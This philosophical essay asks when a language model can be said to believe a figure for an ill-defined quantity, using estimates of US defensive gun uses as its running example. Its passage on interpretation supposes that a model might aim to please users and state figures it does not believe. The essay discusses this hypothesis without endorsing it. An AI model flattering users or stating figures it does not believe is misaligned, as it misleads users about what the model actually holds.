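# When is it justified to say that a language model believes something about an ill-defined quantity?

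## What makes a quantity ill-defined, and why does it matter for belief?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue any text it receives. Its developers have trained it further to answer questions. People often ask these models for quantities, and the models nearly always give a figure. We naturally say, then, that the model thinks unemployment is 4 percent, or believes that a war killed a certain number of people. Whether these statements are ever literally true is disputed. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) observe that every claim that models understand, reason or believe meets an equally forceful denial.

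A quantity is ill-defined when its description does not fix a single value, because the definition is either incomplete or disputed. Many of the numbers people ask for concern such quantities. It is hard to settle whether a language model believes something even about a simple fact, such as which city is a country's capital, and harder when the quantity is ill-defined.

### Counting defensive gun uses

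Published estimates of how many times a year civilians in the United States use a gun to defend themselves differ by a factor of more than twenty.

The low estimates come from the National Crime Victimization Survey, a household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the Department of Justice. Its data from the early 1990s imply about 116,000 defensive gun uses a year, according to the National Academies' 2005 review, *The Use of Firearms to Defend Against Criminals*. In 2024, McDowall, Wiersema and colleagues used the survey's data from 1987 to 2021 and estimated 61,000 to 65,000 incidents a year, with hardly any change over that period.

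At the high end, the criminologists Kleck and Gertz (1995) estimated 2.2 to 2.5 million uses a year in *Armed Resistance to Crime*, based on a telephone survey of 4,977 adults. Other private surveys have produced estimates closer to theirs than to the government's. Cook and Ludwig (1996) found in *You Got Me* that survey answers implied at least 1.5 million adult users in 1994, and they also asked how credible such figures are. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a survey by William English of Georgetown University produced an estimate of 1.67 million.

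The top figure of 2.5 million has many critics, including the research institute RAND, which judged it "not plausible", according to The Trace (2022), a news outlet that covers gun violence. RAND researchers now cite a range from 65,000 to more than one million. In *Disparities in the prevalence and reporting of civilian justifiable firearm homicide*, Rencken, Smart and colleagues (2026) attribute the spread partly to different data sources and partly to different definitions.

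Some of the gap is survey error. People forget incidents, or they move an old one into the period the interviewer asks about. Someone who carried a gun illegally may not want to tell a federal employee who has just written down his name and address, which is a large part of Kleck and Gertz's case against the government survey. But because defensive gun use is rare, wrong answers can also inflate the estimate. If 10 people in a sample of 1,000 really used a gun in self-defense, then 990 people can wrongly say yes and only 10 can wrongly say no. The 2.5 million figure is about 1.3 percent of American adults in 1993, so false answers from 13 people in every 1,000 would produce it even if there were no real incidents. The National Academies committee knew of no factual basis for deciding whether the errors raised or lowered the estimates on balance.

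The same doubt applies to more recent work. Anestis, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use*, call estimates in the millions implausible. Yet in their own survey, 20 of the 3,000 adults with access to a gun, about 0.7 percent, said they had shown it to someone threatening them in the past year. If the sample is representative, roughly 100 million American adults have such access. Taken at face value, the survey therefore implies that 700,000 of them did this, ten times the government's number.

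The rest of the gap comes from counting different things. Interviewers for the government survey first ask whether the respondent has been the victim of certain crimes in the past six months, and only those who say yes are asked what they did to protect themselves. A homeowner who scared off a stranger before any crime took place is never asked about it. Kleck and Gertz's interviewers asked everybody whether they or someone in their household had used a gun, "even if it was not fired", to protect themselves or their property. Kleck and Gertz counted an incident as genuine only if it involved a human adversary, actual contact with that person, a specific crime that the defender thought was under way, and some use of the gun, even if only a spoken threat. They did not try to judge whether the defence was lawful.

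McDowall, Loftin and Presser (2000), in *Measuring Civilian Defensive Firearm Use*, tried to separate the effects of error and definition. They asked respondents in about 3,000 households both sets of questions, half in one order and half in the other. The government's questions produced about a third as many reports as the other set. Question content therefore accounts for a factor of roughly three in the 22-fold gap, which leaves a factor of about seven for anonymity, memory, sampling and false reports. This split is rough because the sample over-represented gun owners and because the factor of three itself mixes definition with error, since a victim who hides an assault from the interviewer is never asked about self-defence.

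Even with a complete film of every encounter in the country for a year, which would remove survey error, a viewer could not total the defensive gun uses without first deciding what to count. Among Anestis and colleagues' respondents, 250 had at some time used a gun defensively if telling an adversary about the gun is enough, but only 37 had fired at anyone. That choice changes the count nearly sevenfold among the same respondents.

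It is also not always clear who is defending against whom. For *Defensive gun use*, Hemenway, Shawah and Lites (2022) read news reports of 418 incidents, nearly all of which had involved the police, and found it difficult to tell the criminal from the victim in 19 percent of them. In *Dual pathways of concealed gun carrying and use from adolescence to adulthood*, a 25-year study, nearly 30 percent of respondents described a first defensive use against someone who was neither committing a crime nor quarrelling with them. The National Academies committee imagined a person who always wears a handgun in a visible holster. It is unclear how many times a year that person uses the gun for protection. The committee concluded that much of the debate may come from "an ill-defined question, rather than measurement error per se".

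### Four kinds of quantity

The imaginary film is a useful test, because it separates numbers that nobody has managed to observe from numbers that observation could not settle.

A county's official unemployment rate is a measured quantity. Broadly, official statisticians count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for work in the past four weeks, and they divide the total by the labour force. People argue about whether this convention is a good one, since it doesn't count those who have given up looking. But given the rule, "the official unemployment rate in this county last October" refers to one number, and the government publishes an estimate of it.

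By contrast, the number of burglaries in the same county that nobody reported to the police is an unmeasured quantity with a definite value. The Bureau of Justice Statistics uses the victimization survey to estimate unreported crime, and publishes the rate of violent victimization next to the rate that victims reported. But a national sample is too small to give a count for most counties. The burglaries still happened, and the film would show how many there were, apart from a few borderline cases.

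The number of defensive gun uses is incompletely defined. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard glossary of measurement science, uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of measurement uncertainty that arises because any definition contains only a finite amount of detail. For example, "the temperature of a room" does not specify where in the room or at what time. A better thermometer does not reduce this uncertainty, which limits the precision anyone can reach until someone fills in the definition. The uncertainty is perhaps a few degrees for a room and a factor of several for defensive gun uses.

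Rencken and colleagues use the same phrase about defensive gun use, and they respond in the usual way, by picking a narrower target that has an agreed definition, in their case killings that law enforcement classes as justifiable. This is a precisification, one exact definition that the loose quantity could have. Even with this definition, two federal datasets gave different counts for the same states and years, 1,887 and 1,576, partly because of gaps in coverage and perhaps partly because officials classify cases differently.

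The share of a pay gap that is due to discrimination is ill-defined because the concept itself is unclear. An economist can compare men and women who have the same occupation, hours and experience, and call whatever gap remains discrimination. A critic will reply that if employers steer women away from well-paid occupations, holding occupation fixed hides part of the discrimination. Someone else will answer that the women chose their occupations. The film would not settle this argument, because it would show what people earned but not what they would have earned in a fairer labour market, and the parties disagree about what a fairer market would look like.

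In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called such cases "essentially contested concepts", with art, democracy and social justice among his examples. He argued that these concepts involve a value judgement and have several components, which different people weigh differently. Each side knows that others contest its usage and defends its own with real arguments, and no neutral procedure settles the dispute. More detail therefore helps less here than it does with a room's temperature. Most researchers could accept a committee's definition of "defensive gun use" for counting purposes, but a committee that defined discrimination would be taking a side in the dispute over what the word means.

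The two kinds are not sharply distinct. The word "defensive" also expresses approval, and some of the disagreement over guns is about who deserves that approval.

### How a language model produces a number

Suppose a user sends a model the question "How many defensive gun uses are there in the United States each year?" The text a user sends is the prompt. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and at each layer the list for one token takes in information from the lists for others, so that the entry for "uses" comes to reflect that the uses are defensive and involve guns. The list of numbers that the model computes at one layer is a hidden state. From the final one the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the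 scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and p_i is the probability that token i comes next. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

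So a model can produce a number in pieces. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives "2" a probability of 0.5 as the first piece and "6" a probability of 0.3. Starting with "2" may lead to "2.5 million", and starting with "6" may lead to "65,000". Asking the same question twice can then give answers that differ by a factor of nearly forty. Many current models write out long working before they answer, and some search the web first, but they produce the working by the same token-by-token procedure.

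The scores depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that developers set in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across what are often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Articles that put defensive gun uses at 2.5 million and articles that put them at 65,000 both affect the weights. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using example conversations and then people's rankings of rival answers. The people ranking answers can look up a county's unemployment rate and mark down a wrong figure, but they can't look up the number of defensive gun uses, so they can reward only answers that sound reasonable.

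None of this shows that models lack beliefs. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to argue that a system does nothing but predict tokens because its developers first trained it to predict them. But a token's probability is not, on its own, a credence, or degree of belief. If a model gives the token "2" a probability of 0.5, that may reflect little more than how often people write "2.5 million", rather than a credence of one half in that figure.

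### What the number leaves open

A model can answer all four questions with numbers in the same format and the same assured tone. The unemployment rate may be a published figure stored in the weights during training. The burglary count may be an estimate that the model makes from national rates. A reader who sees only the answer "400,000" for defensive gun uses cannot tell whether it is an estimate under a particular definition, a compromise between 65,000 and 2.5 million that fits no definition anyone has used, or a figure with no history before the prompt.

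This matters for belief because beliefs can be right or wrong. A belief about the number of unreported burglaries is right or wrong even if nobody ever finds out which. An estimate of 400,000 defensive gun uses could be close to the truth on one definition and far off on another, so unless something about the model ties the number to a definition, it is unclear what the supposed belief would be about.

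Researchers already use language models to make judgements of this kind. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading social science journals and found 27 papers in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, mostly by labelling texts. Those papers contained 50 measurement tasks, and in 29 of them the researchers did not try to define the concept. In one task, they asked the model whether a post was "offensive" without defining the word. The model's answer then depends on how it interprets the word, and a 1 or 0 does not show which interpretation it used or whether it used the same one for the next post.

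Deciding whether a number expresses a belief therefore takes evidence beyond the number, and four criteria suggest what to look for. Consistency requires that different ways of eliciting a belief, such as a direct question, a ranking or a bet, produce answers that agree. Representational stability requires that what researchers read from the model's hidden states persist when the wording, context or assumptions change. Use requires that the supposed belief help determine what the model then says and chooses. Calibration requires that stated confidence match how often the model's claims turn out to be true. Researchers can check this for an unemployment rate but can hardly formulate it for a quantity with no single true value.

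## What do theories of belief require of a model?

Suppose a model answers the question about defensive gun uses with "about 400,000 a year". Whether it believes this depends partly on the model and partly on what a belief is, which philosophers have not settled. A representationalist would look inside the model for a stored representation of that claim. Dispositionalists and interpretationists would look at what the model says and does across many situations, and a decision theorist would look at its choices.

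### Stored contents

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended representationalism, the view that believing it is raining means having an internal state that represents rain and functions as a belief. For example, the state leads to further conclusions and, together with a wish to stay dry, makes the believer pick up an umbrella. In a language model, the obvious candidates for such states are hidden states. Millière and Buckner explain that theories of representation have converged on requiring that a state carry information about what it represents and that the system use that information. Researchers check for information by training a probe, a small separate model, to read the represented property from the hidden states. They check for use by altering the hidden states and seeing whether the output changes to match.

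A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which is hard to establish when the quantity is ill-defined. Suppose flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, and bees occasionally cause it too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent flies-or-bees, and the frog would never make a mistake. The usual answer is that the state's function is to detect flies, because evolution kept it for helping frogs catch them, so a response to a bee is an error. Now suppose articles using a dozen definitions of defensive gun use helped to shape a model's hidden state. If that state represents the count under any of those definitions, hardly any figure between 65,000 and 2.5 million would be wrong. A representationalist needs a reason to say that the state's function is to track one count rather than another, and it isn't obvious that training supplies such a reason.

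Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend a stricter version of the account that includes features of human psychology, such as the discomfort people feel when evidence goes against their beliefs. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) thinks language models are unlikely to meet this standard, but doubts that it suits the question. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of cell, so a biologist who wanted to understand vision in animals generally would not define it by the vertebrate kind.

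### Patterns of behaviour

Dispositionalists think the internal machinery matters only because of what it makes a believer do. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. To have this belief is to be disposed to call them hideous if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think a little less of a friend's taste for wearing them. On this view, beliefs resemble personality traits. An extravert's brain produces extraverted behaviour, but the person is an extravert because of the pattern of behaviour, whatever sort of brain produces it.

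Patterns can be incomplete. Where someone has some of the dispositions and lacks others, Schwitzgebel speaks of an in-between case, and he doesn't think there must be a hidden fact that would turn it into a yes or a no. Because he counts conscious experiences among the dispositions, a system without any would be an in-between believer at best. For practical purposes he therefore proposes a second notion, which he writes as "belief" with an asterisk and which leaves experience out. Roughly, a model has the starred belief that there are about 400,000 defensive gun uses a year if it meets five conditions:

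- It consistently gives that figure, or something equivalent, when someone asks.
- It often relies on the figure when the figure is relevant, for instance when a user asks whether Americans use guns more often in defence or in crime.
- It rarely denies the figure or professes ignorance.
- It draws the obvious consequences, such as that there are more than a thousand uses a day.
- It keeps to all this unless it meets contrary evidence.

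In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that models did well on facts such as the capital of France and badly on much else. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then counted to cobalt in the same reply. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it ranked waffles above eggs. Both models are now old. Better training removes errors like the one about manganese, because the periodic table gives a fixed answer to learn, but it may not make a ranking of breakfasts consistent. A count of defensive gun uses has something in common with both cases.

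The two accounts disagree most clearly about a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. A representationalist can deny that the machine believes anything, but someone who cares only about behaviour can't. Language models are not literally tables of this kind, as Millière and Buckner point out, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But the case still affects how to test a model for belief. If internal structure can disqualify a system from having beliefs, questioning it can never be enough to show that it has them. Otherwise, probing its internals is optional. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that behaviour should come first because the internal methods are too fragile.

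### Interpretation and the principle of charity

Interpretationists also rely on behaviour, but they define belief by what best explains that behaviour. On this view, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system need not be conscious or even intelligent. Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, was willing to say that a chess computer wants to win and believes that its queen is in danger, because thinking of it that way lets a person predict its moves. He argued that beliefs are not merely a convenience, because these predictions succeed by picking out real patterns that a description of the circuits would miss.

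On this account, an interpreter has to work out a system's beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. If a model aims to inform, its answer of 400,000 is evidence that it believes the figure. If it aims to please a user who has just called the low estimates propaganda, the same answer is evidence of what it believes the user wants. Without some further rule, almost any belief will fit the model's behavior, given a strange enough desire.

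The usual further rule is the principle of charity. Donald Davidson asked how someone could begin to interpret a speaker of an unknown language. Suppose the speaker utters the same sentence whenever it starts to rain. An interpreter would naturally take it to mean "it is raining", which assumes that the speaker is right about the weather. Without that assumption, the sentence might mean "it is dry" and the speaker might always be mistaken. Davidson concluded that interpreters must treat their subjects as mostly right and mostly consistent, or they will find no beliefs at all. David Lewis preferred a version in which the interpreter attributes the beliefs, including mistaken ones, that the interpreter would or should have formed with the subject's evidence and training.

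Davidson's version works for rain because the interpreter can see the rain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) remark in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that nobody begins with the stranger's views on monetary policy. An interpreter of the answer "400,000" is in a much worse position. The figure might be a claim about incidents of the kind the government survey counts, or about the far broader class that Kleck and Gertz counted. A charitable interpreter should choose the reading on which the model is right, but doesn't know which reading that is. An interpreter who knew all the facts could excuse nearly any answer, because the possible definitions are so varied that a wide range of figures would be true on one or another of them.

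Lewis's version of charity helps only a little more. An interpreter who asks what a sensible reader of the evidence would conclude can rule out figures such as 12 or 80 million defensive gun uses, but can't settle on one number, because researchers who have read much the same literature defend figures near 65,000 and figures near 2.5 million. The interpreter can still require consistency. Even without knowing how many defensive gun uses there are, the interpreter knows that the ones in which somebody fired cannot outnumber the total.

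### Beliefs recovered from choices

Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that a degree of belief is whatever plays a certain part in choice, and that choices can therefore measure it. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an outcome worth a to her for certain and a gamble that gives her something worth b if a claim is true and c if it is false. Her credence in the claim is then

p = (a − c) / (b − c)

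If the prizes are worth 10 and 0, and she would swap the gamble for a certain 3, her credence is 0.3. Ramsey also showed how to derive the values a, b and c from her preferences, so that the method does not have to assume them. Leonard Savage later proved a general result. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms (for example, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then she chooses as though she had credences p and values u and always took the act f with the highest expected value:

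EU(f) = Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s))

Here s runs over the ways the world might be, and f(s) is what the act leads to if the world is that way.

Researchers who work with people often take a shortcut. They ask for a credence and pay for accuracy, using a rule that makes honesty the best policy. Under one such rule, based on the Brier score, a forecaster who announces x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone whose real credence is p then expects to receive

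p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p + p² − (x − p)²

Only the last term depends on x, and the loss from it is zero when x equals p. Anyone who wants as much money as possible should therefore announce her real credence.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that any of this transfers to language models. A researcher can promise a model a payment, but the model can't receive it, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They also find it unclear whether models have the kind of preferences the theorems assume. Other ways to measure a credence also have problems. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that a model's stated confidence is partly a product of random sampling, and that the share of repeated runs that agree depends on settings the user controls, such as the temperature.

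Decision theorists may reply that they use "belief" in a weaker sense, often just as the name for a probability distribution that someone has elicited. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a blog post from January 2026, a speaker uses the word this way about language models. When the audience objects, the speaker switches to "risk representations" and eventually to "pseudo-probability vectors". The speaker rightly points out that nobody concludes people have no beliefs, even though the beliefs people report also change with the method of asking and often fail to explain their decisions.

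### When several attributions fit equally well

A model's choices can be perfectly consistent and still not determine what it believes. For example, two models might advise legislators on gun restrictions and oppose those that would prevent too much valuable self-defence. One estimates two million defensive gun uses a year and gives each a weight of 1, while the other estimates 100,000 and gives each a weight of 20. If only the weighted total matters, they will give the same advice on every proposal. Savage derived a single set of credences from an agent's choices by assuming that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever the facts are. Without that assumption, different credences can predict exactly the same choices if the values are changed to compensate.

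Similarly, the reply "about 400,000" is consistent with a belief about the quantity under the broad definition, a belief about it under the narrow one, or no belief about either. Further questions can help distinguish these cases. For example, if the model was using the narrow definition, it should give a much higher number when a user asks it to include people who scared off a stranger before any crime took place.

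Some rival attributions of belief are harder to tell apart. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible explanation is that every conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has one stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it does not believe, in which case contradictory answers are evidence of lying. A sceptic would take the same answers as evidence that the model has no beliefs at all.

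Davidson accepted that several interpretations can fit the same behaviour equally well. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without contradicting each other. The comparison doesn't fit the gun case well, because "the model thinks there are two million" and "the model thinks there are 100,000" do contradict each other. Representationalists can hope to find something in the hidden states that shows which is right. For those who rely on behaviour, the cautious course is to attribute only what all the good interpretations share. If these agree only that the model takes the number to be between ten thousand and ten million, an interpreter would be justified in attributing the belief that the number is in that range, but not the belief that it is 400,000.

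### The sceptical case

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask what a language model believes. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a language model on its own has no real knowledge, because it only predicts how a text will continue. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns of the conversation well enough to imitate one of the islanders. Then the other islander invents a catapult and wants to discuss it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will be unable to respond sensibly, because it has learned only which words follow which, and nothing connects its words to catapults. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further about language in *The Outputs of LLMs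 Are Meaningless* (2025), arguing that what a model writes has no meaning, though they accept that people can gain knowledge from it.

The standard reply is that a training objective does not settle how a system meets it, which is also the thought behind the charge of a redescription fallacy. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, and in doing so produced an animal that tracks the truth about some matters. Predicting text may likewise be easier for a system that keeps track of what the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that scientists form hypotheses about particles they can't see from the patterns those particles leave, and that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about islands in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus would then represent the catapult.

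A language model can learn to predict moves in the board game Othello by keeping track of a board it has never been shown. Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. Using probes on the model's hidden states, they could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When they altered the hidden states to flip a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Later work complicated this result, and Millière and Buckner describe the model's method as a collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules.

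The reply shows that models could have beliefs, but it gives less support for beliefs about an ill-defined quantity than for beliefs about an Othello board. Tracking the board helps a model predict moves because the board constrains which moves are legal, and tracking the capital of France helps it predict text because nearly everyone who writes about it gets it right. But the number that follows "defensive gun uses each year" depends mainly on who is writing and which survey they trust. A model could predict such sentences very well by tracking the kinds of author, without any estimate of its own. Post-training might change this. Millière and Buckner mention an argument that training on human preferences rewards internal states for contributing to factually accurate answers, and so gives them the function of representing the world. But this works only where the people ranking the answers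 can check them, and they can't check the number of defensive gun uses.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no beliefs, and ask what researchers would have to find inside a model to conclude that it has them. They look inside because a model's behaviour is a poorer guide to belief than a person's, and because researchers have far better access to a model's workings than to a person's. Researchers can read every hidden state, change any of them and start again from the same point. Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria apply to a candidate representation together with the method for reading it.

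To meet the accuracy requirement, what the method reads from the model must be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, which false beliefs would not do. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring only reasonable beliefs, as Lewis might, but decide that reasonableness is too hard to test. They leave contested claims out of the accuracy test.

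Coherence requires that a model's beliefs fit together. A model that gives a claim a credence of 0.7 should give its negation 0.3, and rewording the claim without changing its meaning should make no difference. A method for measuring beliefs should also work on combinations, so if it can read a belief about Paris and a belief about Proust, it should be able to read a belief about both at once. Most accounts of rational credence require coherence, and it is also a practical check on the method. If the method gives different verdicts for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", it is measuring sentences instead of beliefs. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences for even and odd should add up to 1.

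Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a model's beliefs work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. If a model tracked the truth in a different way for every topic, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them where the answer was not already known.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when working out what to say, as a believer relies on a belief. Otherwise, the researcher may have found information in the hidden states that has no effect on what the model says. In the paper's example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. A researcher then shifts the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state as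 a belief.

No single criterion is enough. Many properties, such as being something most Westerners believe, closely match truth on a list of plain facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein's tests with negated sentences showed that some probes had apparently learned such a property instead of truth. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, with no set threshold, and the better it does, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

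These criteria overlap with the four used here (consistency, representational stability, use and calibration) but don't match them one to one. Use is nearly the same in both lists, except that here it also includes evidence from what a model recommends or chooses, whether or not a known internal state is behind it. Coherence is related to consistency, but it concerns what a probe reads, including how one claim bears on another, rather than the model's answers. The requirement that rewording make no difference also belongs to representational stability. Herrmann and Levinstein mostly leave stability over time open, saying only that it may be reasonable to expect some within a single conversation.

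Accuracy and calibration both compare the model with the truth, but a model can be calibrated without being accurate. If half the statements on a list are true, a model that gives each one a credence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, even though its credences don't distinguish the true statements from the false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein mention calibration only in a footnote, as a possible extra test on questions like the one about the stars. Uniformity has no counterpart here, but it is a background assumption whenever someone trains a probe on capital cities and then applies it to defensive gun uses.

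Ill-defined quantities also make it harder to judge whether a model is coherent, because the researcher has to know which sentences mean the same thing. On some definitions, "civilians used guns defensively 400,000 times" and "civilians protected themselves with guns 400,000 times" differ in meaning, even though they look like paraphrases, because a person can brandish a gun at an intruder and fail to protect anything. If a model accepts one sentence and rejects the other, it may be incoherent, or it may be drawing a distinction that the researcher missed.

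### Having a belief and being justified in attributing one

Goldstein and Levinstein apply the rival theories of belief to language models. They find quite strong evidence that models represent the world, but they call the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

Some of that evidence is suggestive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier ChatGPT model made more generous offers as the proposer after first playing the responder. Coding agents provide better evidence. They write a plan, carry it out across many files, run tests and revise the plan when something fails, so Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 remark that models do not engage in long-term planning is out of date. It is natural to describe these agents as having beliefs about the code.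 But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agents' goals and that each session typically starts from nothing, so no lasting body of beliefs builds up. They regard instability across prompts as potentially the most serious threat. They think representationalists have the easier task, because researchers can keep learning about a model's internal workings.

An inconclusive verdict doesn't show that a model lacks a belief, because the model may have beliefs that nobody yet has the evidence to attribute to it. A poker player with a blank face, for example, believes things about her cards that her opponents have no grounds to ascribe to her. People can also have excellent grounds for ascribing a belief that someone lacks, as when a good liar deceives sensible people. How far justified attribution can differ from actual belief depends on the theory. Representationalists hold that a belief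 is an internal state, and that even flawless behaviour is only evidence of it. Interpretationists hold that a model has a belief if attributing that belief explains its behaviour well. But this behaviour includes what the model would do in situations that nobody has tried, so a hundred answers that agree can still mislead.

A model's statements about its own beliefs are weak evidence that it has any. Shevlin points out that human writing is full of phrases such as "I think" and "I believe", so a model trained on it would produce them whether or not it had beliefs. Some of a model's statements about itself are plainly false. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine, Claude wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

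Shevlin also separates the question of whether models have mental states from whether it is appropriate for users to attribute them. Someone can deny that models have mental states but accept the attributions because talk of beliefs helps predict what a chatbot will do, as it does with a character in a novel. Usefulness for prediction is a weaker standard than evidence that the attribution is true. Schwitzgebel accepts an attribution that is good enough for the purpose at hand, so the evidence needed depends on the purpose. A user who wants to know whether the model will say 400,000 again tomorrow only needs to ask it a few more times, but a legislator who wants to know whether its advice rests on that figure needs to see what happens to the advice when the figure changes.

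## Can anyone have a belief about a quantity that has no single true value?

People can have the same trouble with "about 400,000" as language models. Suppose a criminologist has watched complete film of every armed encounter in the United States last year and counted the defensive gun uses without a mistake. She gets 0.1 million on a narrow definition of defensive gun use, 0.5 million on a moderate one and 2.5 million on a broad one. (These figures are illustrative, though they roughly span the published estimates.) She already knows about every incident, but if someone asks her whether there were more than one million defensive gun uses, it isn't obvious what she can believe.

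### Truth on every definition

The most popular treatment of such sentences is supervaluationism. It counts a sentence as determinately true if it is true on every admissible precisification, as determinately false if it is false on every one, and as indeterminate if they disagree. The criminologist's three definitions give these results:

| Sentence | Narrow (0.1 million) | Middle (0.5 million) | Broad (2.5 million) | Verdict |
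|---|---|---|---|---|
| There were more than 50,000 | true | true | true | determinately true |
| There were more than one million | false | false | true | indeterminate |
| There were more than five million | false | false | false | determinately false |
| There were more than one million, or there were not | true | true | true | determinately true |

The last row may look odd, because the whole sentence is determinately true but neither half is. Supervaluationists accept this because it lets them keep classical logic. By the same reasoning, "exactly one number is the number of defensive gun uses" is determinately true, because each definition gives exactly one number. But no particular number is determinately that number, which is the sense in which the quantity has no single true value.

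The verdicts depend on which definitions are admissible. If the criminologist adds a fourth definition, which requires that somebody fire the gun, and counts only 20,000 such incidents, then "more than 50,000" becomes indeterminate too. Supervaluationism does not settle which definitions are admissible. Hartry Field (2000) points out in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* that a precisification has to include everything the term determinately applies to and exclude everything it determinately doesn't, so anyone choosing the definitions already needs some grasp of what is determinate.

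Ordinary usage provides some of that grasp. Soames (2010), in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, holds that a vague term has rules for when it applies and rules for when it doesn't, and that some cases fall under neither. Shooting at an armed burglar is a defensive gun use and shooting a deer is not, but no rule settles whether wearing a handgun in a visible holster all year counts as one.

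### What to think of "more than one million"

Field's answer is that the criminologist should have a low degree of belief in the sentence and also in its negation. He starts with an ordinary probability function P, which he treats as a mere calculating device, and sets a person's degree of belief Q in a sentence A equal to the probability that A is determinately true:

Q(A) = P(determinately A)

Q(A) + Q(not-A) = 1 − P(A is indeterminate)

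The criminologist is sure that "more than one million" is indeterminate, so she gives credence 0 to it and to its negation, and credence 1 to the claim that one or the other holds. She also gives credence 1 to "more than 50,000".

The formula also applies to someone who has not seen the film. Suppose this person assigns probability 0.2 to the count exceeding a million on every definition, 0.3 to it exceeding a million on none, and 0.5 to the definitions disagreeing. Then Q is 0.2 for the sentence and 0.3 for its negation. The remaining 0.5 is the person's probability that the question has no answer, rather than an unknown one.

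*Indeterminacy and Triviality* (Santorio and Williams, 2022) shows that a credence of zero is hard to avoid, even for a sentence that is true on one definition in three. Its first premise is that anyone who is certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinately true. The second is that if learning A would make someone certain of B, they should already be at least as confident of B as of A. If the criminologist learned that there were more than one million, she would have to be certain that this was determinately true. Her credence in "more than one million" therefore cannot exceed her credence that it is determinately true, which is zero.

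Santorio and Williams find this puzzling because the conclusion seems wrong in other cases. Someone who thinks the future is open may hold that it is indeterminate whether he will catch the afternoon train, yet not utterly disbelieve that he will. Santorio and Williams suspect that the usual assumptions about learning may be wrong. The conclusion seems less strange for defensive gun uses. Whether he catches the train will be settled in time, but what counts as a defensive gun use will stay unsettled unless someone chooses a definition.

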